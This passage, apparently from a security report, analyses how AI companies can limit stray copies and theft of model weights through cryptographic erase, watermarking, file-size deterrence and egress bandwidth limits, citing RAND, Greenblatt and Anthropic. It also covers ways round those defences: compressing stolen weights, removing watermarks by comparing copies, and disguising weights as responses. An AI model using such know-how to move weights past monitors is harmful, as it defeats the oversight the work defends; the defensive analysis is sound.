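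For most stray copies, ordinary deletion is enough at first, as long as it includes snapshots and backups. It stops colleagues from finding and copying the file, and recovering leftover data from a drive inside a guarded data centre takes much more effort. The risk increases when the drive leaves the building. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that a company loses control of a drive it returns under warranty and won't get back, so it should purge or destroy the drive first. They also advise against shredding drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much in a small area.

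### Destroying the encryption key

If the company encrypts a checkpoint before storing it and later destroys every copy of the key, all the data encrypted with that key becomes unreadable, including snapshots, backups and forgotten copies. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It typically takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only practical way to erase copies in rented cloud storage.

SL2 already requires 256-bit encryption and a key management system, but the company also has to decide carefully what each key protects. If one key protects the whole store, destroying that key makes every model in the store unreadable. If each checkpoint has its own key, the company can delete one checkpoint and keep the rest. To withdraw an engineer's copy without losing the original, the company needs a separate key for that copy.

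Disk encryption is much less useful for this purpose. The key belongs to the disk, and the system decrypts any file a logged-in user opens. If she copies the file to another machine, destroying the first disk's key doesn't affect the new copy.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase if someone stored sensitive data on the device before turning on encryption. According to NIST, the final version adds guidance on when keys managed outside the storage device are acceptable. Cryptographic erase also fails if a backup of the key survives. Companies usually keep backups because accidentally losing a key could destroy a valuable model, so the deletion procedure has to include those backups.

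Destroying the key can't affect a copy that someone has already decrypted. Software has to decrypt the weights to run or convert them, and whatever it writes to disk may be unencrypted. Suppose that in the invented week the training job had encrypted the checkpoint with its own key, and the engineer had copied the encrypted files and decrypted them only in memory. Destroying the key would make four of the nine copies unreadable: the controlled store, its backup and the two scratch directories. The other five would still work, because they came directly or indirectly from the evaluator's decrypted conversion.

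Destroying the encryption keys therefore works best when staff can use the weights only through interfaces that never give them a decrypted file, as RAND recommends for SL3. If staff can decrypt the weights to disk, the company still has to find and delete each decrypted copy.

### Marking copies so that a leak is traceable

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how much a thief could compress stolen weights, but it also tests a watermark for tracing a leaked copy to its source. The researchers hid a 128-bit message in a single matrix of a language model. The message is meant to record when and where the company made the copy, and the version described in detail contains a timestamp.

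They first added error-correcting bits and padding, which expanded the message to 640 bits. They then chose *R* weights at random and spread every bit over all of them. If bit *k* is *b_k* (+1 or −1) and *S_kr* is a secret random sign for bit *k* and weight *r*, the change to weight *r* is

Δ*w_r* = γ Σ_*k* *b_k* *S_kr*, with γ = 6σ/√*R*

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the matrix. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its secret sign for that bit, adds the results and divides by γ*R*. The ordinary weights mostly cancel out, which leaves a number close to +1 or −1. The factor of 6 puts that number about six standard deviations away from zero before any fine-tuning, so errors should be very rare. Brown and colleagues also adjusted the mark to interfere as little as possible with fine-tuning.

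Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU once the weights and data were loaded. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, using a range of learning rates. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the whole message. A code of this type can correct only about 7 wrong bits out of 511, or 1.4%, so the actual error rate was presumably no higher than that.

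This is encouraging but limited evidence. In the same paper, restoring heavily compressed models takes up to a billion tokens of training, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A mark that survives light fine-tuning might not survive that treatment. Ordinary 4-bit rounding is probably less of a threat, since its errors are small compared with the spread of the weights, but the experiment covers only fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues also didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

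A company could give each authorized copy a unique mark and record it in the registry. If a quantized version later appeared on a public website and the mark had survived quantization, the company might be able to use it to find the registry entry for the source copy. The same method could trace stray copies inside the company. Marking changes a file's hash, so the registry would need to store new hashes for each marked copy.

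The mark in leaked weights identifies the copy they were taken from, but not the person who took them. If 12 people could read that copy, the company still has to work out which of them was responsible, perhaps from its access logs. The company also has to obtain the leaked weights to read the mark, so the mark doesn't help if a thief runs the model in private.

Like the watermark in the leaked Mistral model, the mark doesn't prevent copying. Stray copies may make the mark easier to remove, because someone who finds two copies of the same checkpoint with different marks can subtract one from the other to see which weights the company changed.

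## Whether large files deter casual copying

If model files were too large to copy casually, a company would have fewer stray copies to trace. RAND's 2024 report relies partly on this idea. It assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will grow substantially, which makes unauthorized copying "easier to monitor or prevent".

The argument that file size deters casual copying is strongest when comparing weights with other secrets. An employee can email a customer list or memorize a design idea, but nobody can do either with 2 TB of weights. Copying that much over an office network takes hours, requires a disk with 2 TB free, and produces far more traffic than most people's daily work. If model size grows faster than disk capacity and network speed, careless copying will become harder every year.

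RAND gives weak evidence for the size itself, citing an estimate from a 2023 podcast that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. The estimate is plausible. Brown and colleagues similarly assume, in their work on weight theft, that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. At 4 bits, the same model would take up only 900 GB.

A file's size could deter copying in three ways. A slow connection could make the copy tedious, the transfer could stand out to whoever monitors the network if there is little other traffic, or the copy could be impossible because no available disk has enough free space.

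### How long a copy takes

The minimum time for a copy follows from the file size and the speed of the slowest link:

seconds = bytes × 8 / bits per second

An office connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) therefore takes at least 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to transfer the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter example. The table compares this connection with three other routes. The server speed comes from *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of model startup times that used a machine with four solid-state drives able to write a combined 15 GB per second. The speeds of the portable drive and the home connection are assumptions about ordinary equipment.

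| Route | 168 MB adapter | 35 GB | 140 GB | 500 GB | 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast cluster network to a server disk, 15 GB/s | 0.01 seconds | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 33 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| Portable drive, 1 GB/s | 0.2 seconds | 35 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 8 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Office network, 1 Gbit/s | 1.3 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 19 minutes | 67 minutes | 4.4 hours |
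| Home upload, 20 Mbit/s | 67 seconds | 3.9 hours | 16 hours | 2.3 days | 9.3 days |

Real copies usually take longer, because other people share the network and many portable drives slow down during long writes. Copies between the memories of linked processors can be much faster. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes a system for loading models across a rack of servers, in which GPUs passed weights to one another at about 735 GB per second. At that rate, copying 2 TB would take less than three seconds.

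These times are a weak deterrent inside a company, because a person can start the copy with one command and do something else while it runs. Even the 4.4-hour copy will finish overnight. Home upload is the only route in the table where the wait for a large model would put off most people, but someone who wants the model at home can carry it there on a drive.

Disk space sets a firmer limit. On a laptop with half of its 1 TB disk free, a 35 GB file uses 7% of the free space and a 140 GB file uses 28%. A 500 GB file fills it, which would leave the laptop barely usable, and a 2 TB file doesn't fit. But this limit is easy to get around with a portable drive, since a 4 TB drive would hold two copies of the 2 TB file.

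### What a monitor would notice

A large copy is hard to notice by its size on a training cluster because routine traffic there is also large. In the one-trillion-parameter example, each save writes a 14 TB checkpoint, so someone who copies the 2 TB of weights to another directory moves only a seventh as much data as one save. The copy would occupy less than 0.1% of a 2,252 TB storage system. Anyone looking for it there therefore has to check which files moved and where they went.

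Copying the same 2 TB to an office computer would keep a 1 Gbit/s connection fully busy for hours. RAND's assumption is more convincing in this case, and it may fit careless staff better than thieves. A thief can spread a transfer over weeks to avoid attention, but an engineer who wants a copy for her own convenience has no reason to slow or disguise the transfer. A simple alert would catch her if someone has set one up.

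The alert's threshold determines which copies it catches. An alert set at 100 GB per computer per day would report the 140 GB model but miss the 35 GB version, whose transfer takes under five minutes and looks much like a download of a large dataset or disk image. A 20 GB threshold would catch both, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary work. Neither threshold would catch someone copying the weights to a portable drive from a workstation that already holds them, because that copy doesn't cross the network.

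### How large the models of 2026 are

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, so open-weight models are the best public reference for size. Willison recorded the sizes of three in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (all 2026). Amazon (2026) released a fourth, Ergo, in December, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives its size at three precisions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these sizes.

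| Model | Parameters | Files | Bits per parameter | Copy time at 1 Gbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July release | 304 billion | 167 GB | 4.4 | 22 minutes |
| Amazon Ergo, 4-bit | 1.1 trillion | 626 GB | 4.6 | 83 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August release | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 | 2.0 hours |
| Amazon Ergo, 8-bit | 1.1 trillion | 1.17 TB | 8.5 | 2.6 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 3.5 hours |
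| Amazon Ergo, 16-bit | 1.1 trillion | 2.22 TB | 16.1 | 4.9 hours |

RAND was right that models would grow, but files have grown more slowly than parameter counts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had one trillion parameters and took up 1.03 TB, or about 8 bits per parameter. A year later, Kimi K3 had 2.8 times as many parameters, but its file was 1.5 times as large because it used about half as many bits per parameter.

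Developers can't repeat that saving often. As a user explained in a Hugging Face discussion, converting Kimi K3 to an ordinary 4-bit format leaves the file about the same size because the weights are already 4-bit. Unless formats well below 4 bits become common, file sizes will follow parameter counts more closely, which strengthens RAND's argument.

A model smaller than a terabyte can also be useful. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the size of Ergo's default version as 626 GB. Amazon reports that Ergo beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, closed models of the previous generation, on Amazon's own unpublished tasks, though it trailed current closed models. The tests may favor Amazon's model, but they suggest that a file small enough for a good laptop's disk can hold abilities that were recently near the frontier.

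Running the model is harder than storing it. Mint gives a minimum of four Nvidia GB300 GPUs for the 4-bit version of Ergo and 16 GPUs for the 16-bit version. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. These hardware requirements probably deter casual copying more than copy time does. Staff make casual copies because they want to use the model, and a researcher gains nothing by taking a 1.56 TB copy on a trip if her laptop can't run the model.

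The size of model that can run on a laptop is increasing, however. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, hoped to run a lightly quantized version of the 284-billion-parameter Flash preview on his laptop, which has 128 GB of memory. To fit, the model would need fewer than 3.6 bits per parameter. He thought the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro preview might run too, if the software read only the parameters it needed from disk. The Pro model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, or about 26 GB at the precision of the released files. Assuming the disk reads 7 GB per second and none of those parameters are already in memory, each token would take almost four seconds. That is too slow for most work, but someone willing to wait could try a few questions.

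People also download models that they can't run at home, so size evidently doesn't stop those who have a use for a model and somewhere to store it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025), a page on Hugging Face, lists 220,000 downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking, which takes up 594 GB. The count doesn't show how many people fetched every file, and automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. But if only 1% of the downloads were complete, that would still be 2,200 copies.

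### Why large files encourage local copies

Slow loading gives staff a reason to keep copies near the processors, and larger models take longer to load. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion. Once running, a model began to answer in under a second. Developers have to reload the whole model whenever they update the weights or change how they divide it among GPUs, so someone testing settings may start it many times a day.

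The larger a model file is, the more reason an engineer has to keep a local copy. Suppose she starts the 140 GB model twelve times in a day. If her machine fetches the weights over a 1 Gbit/s connection each time, she waits 3.7 hours in total. If she saves them after the first download to a disk that reads 25 GB per second, as the drives in *Breaking the Ice* do, each later load takes under six seconds. For a 2 TB model, the local copy would save her more than four hours per start.

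Measurements support this, though the size of the effect depends on the equipment. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a 16.38 GB model took 201 seconds to start from a shared network file system and 138 seconds from local storage. The reported read speeds were 34.7 and 130 MB per second, respectively. At the lower speed, reading the whole file would take almost eight minutes, longer than the entire start-up, so some of the data may already have been in memory. In *FlashBoot*, a common loading method took 116.8 seconds to read the larger of two models from disk. When a background program had read the weights in advance, the remaining wait was 2.1 seconds.

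Two other studies found that loading the weights is a small part of start-up. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds to start, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights, 24.4 to compile the code and 17.2 to set up the software that runs the model. *Breaking the Ice* found that loading took 7–10% of start-up time, and that reading the weights from memory instead of disk made start-up only 4% faster.

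Both studies began with the checkpoint already on the machine's own disk, so their results exclude the time needed to copy it there. If the first study had fetched the roughly 14 GB of weights over a 1 Gbit/s connection, loading would have taken 112 seconds and the start-up about three minutes. The results are still useful to a company that wants fewer copies, because they suggest that keeping an additional copy in memory saves very little time once the weights are on a fast disk, at least for the models tested.

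A company can give engineers less reason to keep local copies by making the controlled store fast. The training job in the one-trillion-parameter example already needs storage that can write about 5 GB per second. If one machine could read at the same rate, it would load the 2 TB model in under seven minutes and the 140 GB model in 28 seconds, so an engineer would have little reason to keep her own copy of the smaller one.

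Keeping models in the servers' main memory would also help, since those copies disappear when the machine restarts. But *InstantInfer* points out that memory may be too small and that software can't always predict which model people will need next, so some copies will probably remain on local disks. If the serving system creates and deletes them, the company at least knows where they are.

### Quotas and storage bills

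Large files take up shared storage, so staff might delete them to stay within quotas or reduce bills. If each user may store 1 TB, an engineer who saves a 980 GB checkpoint to investigate a training fault must delete it before she can save another. The model's weights alone, at 140 GB, would use only 14% of her quota, and a 4-bit version would use 3.5%.

A user could satisfy a storage quota by converting a 980 GB checkpoint to 4 bits and deleting the original. That frees 945 GB, but the remaining 35 GB file still runs the model and fits easily on a laptop. A limit measured in bytes therefore works well against large copies that are awkward to carry, but does little to stop people from keeping small ones that are easy to lose.

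Storage costs are too low to change an individual's behaviour. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, a forgotten 2 TB copy costs $40 a month and the 35 GB version costs 70 cents. Finding out whether anyone still needs the file would probably cost more than that in staff time, and the engineer doesn't pay the storage bill. Teams feel more pressure to save space during training. If the one-trillion-parameter run kept all its full checkpoints, each day's 420 TB would add $8,400 to the monthly bill. But that pressure applies mainly to the bulky optimizer files. To reduce the number of usable copies, a company would have to limit copies directly, for example by allowing each user two registered copies of any model regardless of size.

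### How far a model can be compressed

RAND's assumption also depends on the file staying large. Brown and colleagues tested much stronger compression than ordinary 4-bit quantization on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. A model compressed this much needs further training before it is useful again. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. Log loss measures the error in predicting text, so lower is better.

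| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score | Log loss | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 | 3.28 | None |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 3.33 | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 3.69 | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 4.27 | 1 billion tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 | 2.55 | None |
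| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 2.81 | 50 million tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 3.16 | 50 million tokens |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 | 3.22 | 50 million tokens |

(In the original results, the label "low compression" belongs to the smallest files, which are the most compressed.)

The retraining repaired the models but didn't supply their knowledge. When Brown and colleagues trained a Qwen2-1.5B network with random weights on the same billion tokens, it scored 25.6, about the same as guessing. The developer had trained the original on about seven thousand times as many tokens.

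The headline claim of 16-fold compression without reduced performance is somewhat overstated. It refers to the result at 1.15 bits, and going from 16 bits to 1.15 is 13.9-fold compression. The MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but the log loss rose by 0.41, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third on average. At 2.03 bits, the model was much closer to the original on both measures, so a cautious reading of the experiment is that eightfold compression reduced this model's performance very little.

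The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits, about half of its advantage over a network with random weights. It received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to restore or whether this one needed more tokens.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160-fold, from 140 GB to less than 1 GB, or 0.1 bits per parameter. They based this figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't run full evaluations of the model at that size. Small errors in the weights can still damage a model's answers, so the figure justifies further tests but doesn't show that a working 70-billion-parameter model can be stored in 1 GB.

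If the 1.15-bit result held for large models, the 70-billion-parameter example would shrink to 10 GB and the one-trillion-parameter example to 144 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model that its developer already releases at 4 bits would shrink only 3.5-fold.

Staff who copy for convenience are unlikely to do any of this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would keep one GPU busy for about 12 days, assuming 400 trillion useful operations per second. Someone preparing for a trip would use a standard 4-bit file instead. A thief who finds a stray copy might consider 12 days of computing worthwhile to get a file that is much easier to smuggle out.

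### Where size deters copying and where it doesn't

The effect of size depends on which file someone copies and where it goes.

| Case | Tedium | Visibility | Does it fit? | Does size deter the copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 GB quantized model to a laptop | Under five minutes | Low | Yes | Hardly at all |
| 140 GB or 2 TB of weights to a cluster disk | Seconds or minutes | Very low among training traffic | Yes | No, and slow loading encourages it |
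| 168 MB adapter to any device | About a second | Practically none | Yes | No |
| Frontier model of 1.5 TB or more to a laptop | Several hours | High, if someone monitors the network | Usually not | Yes, in most cases |

RAND covers only models like the one in the last row, so its assumption is reasonable for copies that leave the cluster. The assumption is much weaker inside the cluster, where the first stray copies usually appear. It doesn't extend to the smaller files that a frontier developer produces during development, such as adapters, distilled models and test versions.

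Portable drives weaken even the last case. Copying Kimi K3 from a workstation with access to the files would take 26 minutes at 1 GB per second, and the drive would fit in a pocket. File size won't prevent this, so a company that wants to stop it has to block external storage on every machine that can read the weights.

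## Limiting how fast data can leave

A file's size deters copying only when the network or disk makes copying slow or difficult, and a company can make its outgoing network as slow as it likes. An egress limit caps the rate or amount of data that may leave a protected network. Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that egress limits suit model weights better than most secrets, such as source code or emails, because weights are so large. He suggested that a strict enough limit might stop the weights from leaving even if an attacker controlled every server running the model, while still letting the company serve its customers.

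The delay also discourages casual copying, because an engineer who wants a 140 GB model on her office computer this afternoon will look for another way to do the work.

### How an egress limit works

The company first draws a boundary around the machines that hold the weights. Under RAND's SL4 rules, the boundary can enclose a single server or a whole data centre. If it encloses a data centre, the developer's offices are outside it. Machines inside the boundary exchange data at full speed, so the limit doesn't slow training. It doesn't slow incoming data either.

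All outgoing traffic passes through a few gateways that count it. The count has to be a total across all connections, because if each of 20 servers has its own cap, someone who can log in to all of them can send data out 20 times as fast as the company intended.

The system alerts the security team to unusual traffic and blocks traffic above the cap. At SL3, RAND recommends watching for sudden rises in throughput, long connections and large amounts of output that isn't readable text. A company could set the alert at half the daily allowance, so that someone can phone an engineer before her transfer is blocked.

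Some large transfers are legitimate, so someone must be able to grant exceptions. A company could reuse RAND's SL3 approval rule for full copies of the weights. Changes to the limit itself need similar care. At SL4, RAND recommends that any change to the code controlling access to the weights wait at least 24 hours, which gives several people time to see it and object.

### Choosing the rate

The cap follows from the size of the file and the delay the company wants:

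maximum rate = file size / time the defender wants to gain

For the one-trillion-parameter example, 2 TB over 30 days is about 0.77 MB per second (2,000,000 MB / 2,592,000 seconds), which is 6.2 Mbit/s or 67 GB a day. An ordinary office connection is about 160 times as fast.

The 30-day figure applies only to a file of that size. At the capped rate, a 4-bit copy of the model, which is a quarter of the size, takes 7.5 days to transfer. The 35 GB version of the smaller example model takes 12.6 hours, and a 168 MB adapter takes less than four minutes.

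RAND accounts for part of this problem by advising companies to assume 4-bit weights when they set a limit, whatever precision they actually use. It also warns that, because many frontier models consist of separate experts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For the 2 TB model, that means a cap of 6.7 GB a day, or about 0.6 Mbit/s, at which the adapter could still be copied out in 36 minutes.

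RAND also concedes that rate limits may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous. They already barely work for a company whose main secret is an adapter on a public model.

The right delay depends on what the company expects to do with the time. Thirty days is enough if the security team notices a slow transfer within a week or two, but not if detection takes as long as it did at Anthropic, where contractors misused API access for several weeks before the company discovered it. A more ambitious aim is to delay the transfer until the model is obsolete. If that takes two years, the cap for 2 TB falls to 2.7 GB a day.

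Many systems let users save up unused allowance, which helps people who send data in bursts, but this also weakens the limit for small files. If someone can use a day's allowance of 67 GB at once, they can send out the 35 GB model over a 1 Gbit/s connection in under five minutes. The largest permitted burst should therefore be smaller than the smallest file the company wants to protect.

### RAND's software and hardware limits

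RAND's limit at SL3 is enforced in software and applies to one way of working with the weights, the capped-output server on which researchers run their own code. RAND suggests keeping the server's total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights. A program counts the bytes and stops sending when the allowance runs out. The program is easy to adjust, but an administrator can raise the cap by mistake, and an attacker who takes over the gateway can switch the program off.

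At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside. RAND's example is a cable with limited bandwidth. Nobody can change that bandwidth remotely, even with the right passwords. RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves each year to a total of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research.

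A slow cable delays urgent transfers as well as routine ones. If a new model has to reach another site sooner than the cable can deliver it, someone must carry it there on encrypted disks or replace the cable. Because the cable limits only the rate, capacity left unused overnight can't be saved for later.

SL5 keeps these controls and adds a cap of 50 GB a month on everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper documents. Several people must review each removal, and the storage device must hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, which is 20 GB for a 2 TB model. RAND suggests optical discs. The cap doesn't apply to weights that leave inside the special tamperproof hardware RAND proposes for running models.

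| Limit | Yearly allowance | Time for 2 TB | Time for a 500 GB copy | Time for a 168 MB adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day example | 24 TB | 30 days | 7.5 days | 3.6 minutes |
| SL3: 400 KB per hour for a server | 3.5 GB | 571 years | 143 years | 17.5 days |
| SL3: 1 GB per month for each of 50 researchers | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 10 months | Fits in one person's quota |
| SL4: 5% of 2 TB per year | 100 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 15 hours |
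| SL5: 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 3.3 years | 10 months | Fits in one month's allowance |

RAND's examples are somewhat inconsistent. Fifty researchers with 1 GB a month each can take out 600 GB a year, which is 30% of the 2 TB model and far above the 1% that RAND suggests for the same arrangement. Taking that much would require all 50 to conspire, or one attacker to control all their accounts. One researcher acting alone would need about 42 years to take out the 4-bit copy.

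For this model, the SL5 allowance is six times the SL4 allowance. It covers discs and documents as well as network traffic. Several people check whatever leaves, so SL5 relies more on this review than on limiting the number of bytes.

A company should test its limit on outbound data, because a forgotten network connection would let data bypass it. At SL4, RAND recommends testing with software that runs inside the boundary and repeatedly tries to copy itself to the internet. To test whether staff could copy a checkpoint out for convenience, the company can put a 140 GB file of random numbers on the cluster and ask an engineer to get it onto a laptop by any route she would normally use.

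### The experts' dispute

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would barely restrict legitimate use. Others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate use. RAND's summary doesn't include their reasons, but the claims about legitimate use are fairly easy to test against the data an AI company has to send out.

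The table shows how long various transfers would take at the 30-day cap of 67 GB a day, if nothing else used the connection. The log figure assumes 1,000 servers that each write 100 lines per second, at 200 bytes per line.

| Outgoing data | Size | Time at 67 GB a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements from debugging a training fault | 3.2 MB | 4 seconds |
| One week's output from a team of about 20 AI safety researchers | 5 GB | 1.8 hours |
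| 800,000 saved answers for distillation | 16 GB | 5.8 hours |
| One day of responses from a large public service | 1 TB | 15 days |
| One day of detailed server logs | 1.7 TB | 26 days |
| 16-bit weights for another data centre | 2 TB | 30 days |
| Full checkpoint for another data centre | 14 TB | 210 days |

Most research work fits easily within an egress limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) give the figure for 20 people in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, and estimate that the same team receives about 20 times as much data as it sends. Most datasets are incoming, so the limit doesn't affect them. RAND notes that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or 45 KB per hour, so even its strictest example limit, 400 KB per hour, allows out about as much as nine people could read without a break. The main exception is large outputs, such as activations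 and next-token probabilities, which researchers can analyse inside the boundary.

A company can store its detailed server logs inside the boundary and send out only alerts and summaries, since sending all the logs would exceed the limit. RAND's SL4 rules suggest sending monitoring logs over a one-way link to a separate, isolated network, so that nobody can edit them. That network would also need to be inside the boundary, or the log traffic would use up the allowance.

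User responses are much harder to accommodate, because the cap can't be lower than the traffic customers are paying for. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB, so under a limit that lets all the responses out, copying out a model would take roughly one day.

The 1 TB estimate contains an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converts them at two bytes each to 500 GB instead of 2 TB. The estimate also assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as many, so correcting the error raises it to 4 TB. If only a tenth of the tokens are output, as a reader of the post suggested, it falls to 0.8 TB. The same reader estimated that each data centre sends 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that a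 model takes up 1 to 10 TB. Images and video would add a lot to the traffic, but probably nothing to the size of the weights.

These estimates are rough, but they rule out RAND's 5% limit for a busy public service. A site that sends 1 TB of responses a day would use up its 100 GB annual allowance in 2.4 hours. If the traffic were spread evenly over ten sites, each with its own allowance, the allowances would last one day.

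The sceptics are therefore right about systems that serve the public, at least at the rates RAND suggests, and the supporters are right about research clusters. A company can set different limits for the two kinds of traffic, because customers' responses leave through the API gateway, while an engineer who copies a checkpoint normally uses a staff connection. If the company limits responses to 1 TB a day and all staff connections together to 10 GB a day, customers notice nothing, but the 140 GB model takes two weeks to reach the engineer's office computer. An attacker might disguise the weights as responses to use the faster route, but someone copying a file for convenience wouldn't.

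### Making room for a lower cap

To lower the cap on public services, Rinberg and colleagues build on another of Greenblatt's suggestions, which is to compress responses before they cross the boundary and expand them on the other side. Text compresses much better than weights, so the company could set a lower cap without dropping any responses. They estimate that methods that preserve the exact text could extend a one-day delay to between five and ten days. Methods that preserve only the meaning could extend it far more, but they don't yet work reliably.

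Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed exempting ordinary text from a limit on outgoing data. A language model would check how predictable the data is, and only data that doesn't look like normal text would count toward the limit. With a limit of 1 GB a day, 2 TB of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. The filter could misclassify a lot of legitimate text without much harm, because that text could still leave within the limit.

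Both ideas work best for large files. At 1 GB a day, the 4-bit copy would still take 500 days, but the adapter would take four hours.

### What Anthropic has published about its limits

In its May 2025 report on the protections for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. It described these as more experimental than most of its other new controls, which it called established practice. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic.

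The report doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't work out how long it would take to send the weights out. The limits evidently weren't as strict as Anthropic wanted, since both the report and Anthropic's accompanying announcement say the company expects to lower them until it is very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. The report adds that the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits help it prepare for this.

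To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company that doesn't know its normal traffic can't set a sensible limit or recognize unusual use.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists egress controls first among ten notable security measures. It says they make taking "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, which is more modest than the goal it set in 2025, and it again gives no rate. The list also includes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. These probably do more to prevent stray copies, because they should block a small copy as well as a large one, provided they recognize the file as weights.

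According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. This seems to refer to monitoring how staff use Anthropic's models, rather than monitoring network traffic. But a similar gap in network monitoring would undermine an egress limit, because slowing a transfer doesn't help if nobody notices it.

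In October 2026, alongside its work on isolated networks, Anthropic described a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. As part of this work, it began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, with the stated aim of detecting tampering. The same check might strengthen an egress limit, because a gateway that lets out only verified responses would make it harder to disguise other data as responses. Anthropic doesn't claim to use it this way.

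### Sending weights to other data centres

AI companies want to keep model weights inside their own systems, but they regularly have to send them out. Anthropic serves its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Every new model has to reach the machines behind each service, and under the 30-day cap, sending a 2 TB model would take a month per destination.

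In practice, a company has to send these files by a separate route. It can open a fast encrypted link to a named destination for a few hours, or carry disks between sites, as the draft SL5 standard envisages. The cap applies to neither, so protection depends on the people who approve the transfer. With ten sites and a new version every two weeks, they would have to approve 260 transfers a year. With that many similar requests, they would probably stop reading them closely.

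Each transfer can also leave files behind, such as weights that staff staged on an ordinary server at one end, so the approval should specify who deletes them.

A site that receives a copy of a checkpoint needs its own egress limit. If one of five sites lets data out at full speed, the caps at the other four don't protect the copy stored there. In its 2025 report, Anthropic lists nine security controls that its partners must have. Egress limits aren't among them, though the list may not be complete.

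### Copies that the limit can't reach

Unlike most other controls on stray copies, an egress limit works on every file inside the boundary, including files that nobody remembers. An abandoned checkpoint on scratch storage has no useful access log and perhaps no owner, but it can't leave over the network any faster than the official copy.

The limit has no effect on a copy that is already outside. In the invented week, if the company had put a boundary around its cluster on Monday and capped outgoing data at 4.7 GB a day, the 140 GB model would have taken 30 days to leave. The colleague who started downloading it to a workstation on Thursday would have had about a tenth of it by Sunday. Sending the container image to a registry outside the cluster would have taken another month. The 4-bit version would have needed more than a week to reach the laptop, so the copy would not have finished before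 Friday's trip.

The limit could therefore have prevented three of the seven stray copies, unless someone had granted an exception. The other four would still exist, but inside the boundary. Turning the limit on a week later would have prevented none of the seven. Anyone on the office network could still have copied the model from the workstation in 19 minutes.

The position of the boundary matters as much as the date. If the boundary had enclosed the whole office network, the workstation, the registry and the laptop would all have been inside it on Friday morning. The researcher could then have copied the 4-bit model at full speed and carried it out of the building.

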